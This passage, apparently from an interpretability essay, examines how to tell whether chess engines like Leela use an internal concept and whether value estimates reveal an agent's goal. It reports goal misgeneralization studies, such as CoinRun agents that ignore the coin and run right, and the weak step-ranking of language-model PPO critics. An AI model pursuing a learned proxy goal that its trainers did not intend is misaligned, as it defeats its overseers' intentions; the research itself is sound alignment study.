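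In a real search, the policy path would also include some changes in the moves' average values, because an altered policy can lead the search to different replies. Repeating the experiment with the policy altered only at the root would show how much of the effect depends on those different replies.

Leela also has a third head, which predicts how many moves remain in the game. By default, its search uses this prediction to slightly adjust how it ranks moves. The experiment should either switch this adjustment off or always give the third head the unaltered activations. When the value and policy heads also receive unaltered activations, the results should match those of the ordinary engine.

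Existing experiments have come closest to the condition that alters only the policy. Sandmann and colleagues' search with the second-to-last layer's policy left the value head and the moves-left head connected to the full network, but it replaced a layer's output rather than changing a concept. Their steering experiments cover the one-node case, where also altering the value head would make no difference. Leela's contempt setting resembles the condition that alters only the value, but it adjusts the value head's output by a formula and doesn't change the trunk. None of these experiments measures the interaction, which requires all four conditions with the same intervention.

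## Which output shows that a concept is used?

Even a complete set of measurements may not settle whether a program uses a concept. Suppose an intervention on king safety changes the evaluation a lot, the policy a little, and the played move only in short searches. One researcher could fairly report that the program uses king safety and another that it doesn't, because they mean different things by "use".

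Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare how neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists talk about internal representations. They distinguish four properties an internal state can have: it carries information, the information is relevant to a goal, its format suits later processing, and later processing uses it. A successful linear probe shows that the information is there in a convenient format. To count as used, the information must have a causal effect on something downstream, which in an AlphaZero-style program could be the policy, the value or the played move.

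### Three invented cases

In the first case, White is a rook ahead and keeps the extra rook in every line the search examines. An intervention makes the network represent the material as level. The value falls from 0.80 to 0.05, but the logits of all moves shift by the same amount, so the policy stays the same.

In the second case, Black's bishop on g4 pins White's knight on f3 to the queen on d1. The knight can legally capture a pawn on e5, but Black would then take the queen. The policy gives the capture 5% and a quiet move 95%. An intervention that removes the pin from the network's activations raises the capture to 65% and lowers the quiet move to 35%, while the value rises only from 0.10 to 0.14.

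A very short search can correct this mistake. If it visits the capture first, it reaches a position worth −0.8 to White, and its next two visits go to the quiet move. The correction works even if the researcher intervenes at every position, because once the knight has moved, the bishop attacks the queen directly and there is no pin left to remove.

In the third case, the policy is biased towards safe moves. It gives a safe move a prior of 85% and a sacrifice a prior of 15%, although the safe move leads to a value of 0.05 and the sacrifice to 0.35. An intervention removes the bias and makes the two priors equal, without affecting the value head. With an exploration constant of 1.5 and the earlier approximation for two moves, the search divides its visits as follows.

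| Simulations | Sacrifice's share with the bias | Played move with the bias | Sacrifice's share without the bias | Played move without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 39% | Safe move | 71% | Sacrifice |
| 100 | 62% | Sacrifice | 81% | Sacrifice |
| 400 | 80% | Sacrifice | 89% | Sacrifice |

The bias determines the move only below about 49 simulations. Each output therefore gives a different set of verdicts on the three cases.

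| Case | Effect on the policy | Effect on the value | Effect on the played move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed material lead | None | Large | None |
| Pin | Large | Small | Only in the shortest searches |
| Bias towards safe moves | Large | None | Below about 49 simulations |

### Judging by the policy

One argument for measuring the policy head is that a network uses a concept when the concept influences its choice of move. The policy head ranks the available moves, and reading it before any search separates the network's contribution from the search's. Schut and colleagues do this when they check whether amplifying a concept changes AlphaZero's top move.

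By this standard, the network uses the pin and the preference for safety but not the material lead. The conclusion about the lead is reasonable, since White's choice doesn't depend on it.

However, a concept can influence the network's output without changing the top move. Sandmann and colleagues write that in forgotten puzzles Leela "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it". They also call the look-ahead behind that solution causally important, because cutting the attention entry that carries it makes the correct move less likely. The two statements are compatible if "use" means determining the top move. If a shift in log-odds is enough to count as use, the network does use its look-ahead in these puzzles, but its stronger preference for safe moves outweighs it.

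The log-odds standard seems better, because under the top-move standard a concept would stop counting as used when another reason for the same move became stronger, even if the concept's own contribution stayed the same.

Even with better measurement, the policy head alone doesn't determine the moves that people face, because the engine also searches. In the third case, the policy is strongly biased towards safety, but an engine running 100 simulations still plays the sacrifice.

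### Judging by the value

The value head is the only output that predicts the result of the game, so it shows how much a concept changes the expected outcome. For example, an extra rook can change the value even when it doesn't change the policy. The search also uses the value to choose moves.

A concept can change an evaluation without changing a decision. White's extra rook does so here, but only because White keeps it in every line. If Black could win the rook back in some line, the network's representation of material would lower that line's value and could steer the search away from it. If the program also resigned when its evaluation fell below a threshold, material could affect that decision too. The case therefore shows only that material makes no difference to White's move in this position. Whether the program uses material in general depends on other positions and decisions.

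The objection that a value is a prediction about a particular player is harder to answer. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains this point for language models, where a critic estimates the reward to expect from a partly written answer under the current policy. The critic's target therefore changes as the policy changes. A separate reward model, which scores finished answers, stays fixed during training.

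Suppose two chess programs both represent a pin on an opponent's knight, but only one can follow up by attacking the knight. An accurate value head would raise the expected result for that program because of the pin and barely change it for the other. A small change in value may therefore reflect how the program plays afterwards, and doesn't necessarily mean that the value head doesn't use the pin.

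For the same reason, the value head does not show a program's goal. A program could predict a loss and still play every move to avoid it. In the pin case, the value hardly changes even though the policy now favours a move that loses the queen, so the value may reveal little about the choice of move.

### Judging by the played move

In a match, the network and the search together determine each move. A concept that changes the output of both heads but never changes a move at the search budget used in play has no effect on the opponent. Schut and colleagues use search statistics to discover new concepts because they consider the network and the search to have different but important roles in choosing the move.

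*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, which studies Hex, similarly defines understanding a concept as recognising it and exploiting its implications during play. It treats failing its behavioural tests as evidence that the agent cannot use the concept, and passing them as necessary but not enough to show that the agent has it.

As with the bridges in Hex, search can find the right move without the network representing the concept. In the pin case, the engine avoids losing its queen even after the intervention. The played move therefore doesn't reveal that the unaltered network uses its representation of the pin to steer search away from the capture from the start. Avoiding many such captures lets a program search other moves more deeply in the same time, so the representation may help it win games even when it doesn't change the move played here.

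Whether the played move shows that a concept is used also depends on the node budget. With the same network, the bias towards safe moves determines the choice at 25 simulations but not at 100. If a program's settings stay fixed, it is reasonable to test the concept at the budget the program uses. The result then shows that the preference determines the program's move with 25 simulations, which is a narrower claim than that the program uses the preference.

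### Saying what the concept is used for

A fourth answer is that no single output is enough, because the answer depends on what the concept is used for. A network can use a concept to evaluate positions or to propose moves, and the whole program can use it to choose between moves. In the three cases, the network uses material to evaluate positions, and it uses the pin and the preference for safety mainly to propose moves. The preference for safety also determines which move is played when the search is short.

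Baker and colleagues provide some support for this answer. They count a causal influence on outward behaviour as one kind of use and an influence on other parts of the system as another. For example, a brain may hold information in working memory that never becomes relevant to an action. The memory system has still used that information, even though nobody could detect this from behaviour. They also accept that one internal state can have several causal roles, and so several legitimate descriptions of its use.

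*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical paper about when a network carries out a particular computation, also treats use as relative to a task. Following earlier work by Harding, it sets three conditions for an internal state to represent a property in the context of a task. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Evaluating a position and choosing a move can count as different tasks, so the same state could meet the conditions for one and not the other.

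The main danger of this answer is that it makes it too easy to show that a concept is used. Nearly any change to the trunk will affect some output, so a researcher could always find something that a concept is "used for". The causal abstraction paper discusses a more general version of this problem, citing a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues. Under fairly weak conditions, they found, every network implements every algorithm if the mappings between the two can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper accepts this as a minimal sense of "implements", but says that not every such claim explains much. Its aim is to find descriptions that also predict what the system will do in new situations.

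The condition about misrepresentation suggests how to make claims that a concept is used easier to refute. In the paper's main example, a system has to judge whether two faces show the same expression. If a researcher changes the system's internal state from "same" to "different" while both faces are smiling, the system should give the answer that would be correct if the expressions differed. Any other effect would be weaker evidence that the state represents sameness.

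Adding the pin direction when the knight is not pinned should make knight moves less likely in the policy and leave most other moves in the same order. If the intervention made every forcing move less likely, the direction would probably represent something broader, such as danger. A claim that the value head uses the pin would need a separate prediction, such as that the value should fall more when the knight is needed elsewhere than when it has nothing useful to do.

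With that requirement, the fourth answer is the most convincing. It keeps all the information that the others preserve, and it explains why careful researchers can disagree about the same experiment. It also limits what we can conclude from existing studies. Steering against Leela's safety preferences shows an influence on how the network proposes moves, and the pin study shows an influence on evaluation that may not be specific to pins.

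The reason for asking whether an engine uses a concept usually identifies which use matters. A commentator explaining the engine's evaluation to an audience needs to know which concepts affect the value, while a player preparing to face the engine needs to know which ones affect its moves with the amount of search it will have. Someone deciding whether to trust the engine may want a yes or no, which a list of uses doesn't provide, but they can get one by asking only about the relevant use.

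### Can value estimates reveal an agent's goal?

In chess, the rules define the goal, and the search scores finished games exactly. Researchers who study other agents often can't assume that the agent pursues the reward it was trained on, because it may have learned to pursue something that merely accompanied it. Checking which situations the agent's critic values most doesn't show what the agent pursues, because a high value only means that the critic predicts reward from there. For example, a chess position with an extra rook has a high value, but this doesn't show that the program's goal is to own rooks.

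In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed that the critic and the actor can even respond to different substitutes for the reward. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for the coin, which during training always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent remains capable but pursues the wrong goal.

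The critic evaluated 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The value it assigned was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This suggests that the critic had learned to associate reward with the end of the level.

They then made the final wall permeable. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it reached it, even though the critic's value was highest just before the wall. An agent that acted on those values should have stayed there or come back. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. They add that such a mismatch could make the agent pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true values.

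The experiment is good evidence that the actor and the critic respond to different features, but weaker evidence that the critic has a goal of its own. In training, being at the wall meant that the coin was within reach, so a high value there was a sensible prediction. An agent that runs past the wall has little prospect of further reward, so the fall in value could also be a reasonable prediction. On this reading, the actor and the critic learned different cues for choosing movements and predicting reward, rather than rival goals.

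The training method helps to explain how this can happen. The agents learned through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which adjusts the actor according to each action's estimated advantage over its usual behaviour. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, give the formula for a simple setting in which reward arrives only at the end:

A = R − V(s)

Here R is the final reward and V(s) is the critic's value for the situation where the agent acted. The formula subtracts the same V(s) whichever action the agent takes, so an error in V(s) makes learning noisier but does not, on average, bias it toward any action. The actor can therefore learn to reach the reward without learning to seek situations that the critic values highly. With other PPO settings, the formula also includes the critic's values for later situations, so errors in those values can influence what the actor learns. In either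 case, the actor can choose actions without the critic after training.

Garcin and colleagues found that when the actor and critic had separate representations, the critic's held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than a shared representation did, and the actor's held 20% less. A critic that relies on recognising particular levels could give misleading values in new ones, even if the actor still behaves sensibly.

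No direct replication of the permeable-wall experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. More recent evidence comes from language models trained with PPO to solve mathematical problems. Their critics predict the probability that a partial solution will end in a correct answer. *VinePPO* (2024) reports that its critics looked well trained by a standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in results. The researchers then sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and estimated the true value of each from 256 continuations. For most of training, the critics were near chance at identifying the best of the five.

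These results are compatible because the two tests measure different abilities. A critic that could only distinguish easy problems from hard ones might explain much of the variance in results, but it would be useless for choosing between two steps in the same solution.

Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in 2026. In one example, a model falsely claimed that an equation had only one solution. Its estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's value rose by 0.036. Over many solutions, the critic correctly predicted whether the chance of success would rise or fall in 50.34% of cases early in training and 45.91% at the end. Wang and colleagues then redesigned the critic to build up its value from a separate contribution at each position in the text. With the same actor, this raised accuracy only from 50.70% to 52.71%, although full training with the new critic improved the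 models' average mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points. Using such critics to infer which step a model prefers would therefore be little better than guessing.

Not every value head has this weakness. AlphaZero and Leela solve more puzzles using values alone than using the policy alone, so their value heads evidently distinguish between moves well. A critic can make accurate predictions on average and still rank the available actions incorrectly, so researchers should check its ranking before inferring preferences from it.

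An alternative is to infer the goal from what the agent does. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. Some agents had one goal object, and others had a second one later in training. For each of 276 pairs of objects, the researchers then placed each agent in 100 mazes containing both objects and recorded which it reached first. They fitted a score to each object for each agent, where a larger difference between two scores meant a stronger preference. For 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach first more often.

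The agents' choices were therefore consistent enough to summarise as preferences, even for pairs that had not appeared in training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. A critic's output might not show such a leftover preference, because in the second stage the critic has to predict reward only for the new goal. But behaviour can also fail to show which goal an agent is pursuing. In the original CoinRun levels, running to the coin and running to the right look identical, so researchers have to build situations in which the possible goals lead to different choices.

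Changing how agents train could also make a wrong goal less likely. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training to maximise expected reward with training to minimise worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable reward. It proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when an agent approximately meets the first objective but not when it approximately meets the second. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find a policy that minimised worst-case regret.

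The CoinRun result also doesn't carry over directly to AlphaZero-style programs, because their searches use the value head before every move. If the value head overrates attacks on the king, the search will tend to choose moves that lead to such attacks, unless it searches deep enough to find that they fail. A mistaken association in the value head can then affect play much as a goal would. If the CoinRun agent had chosen its actions by searching for the situations its critic valued most, it would probably have stopped at the wall.
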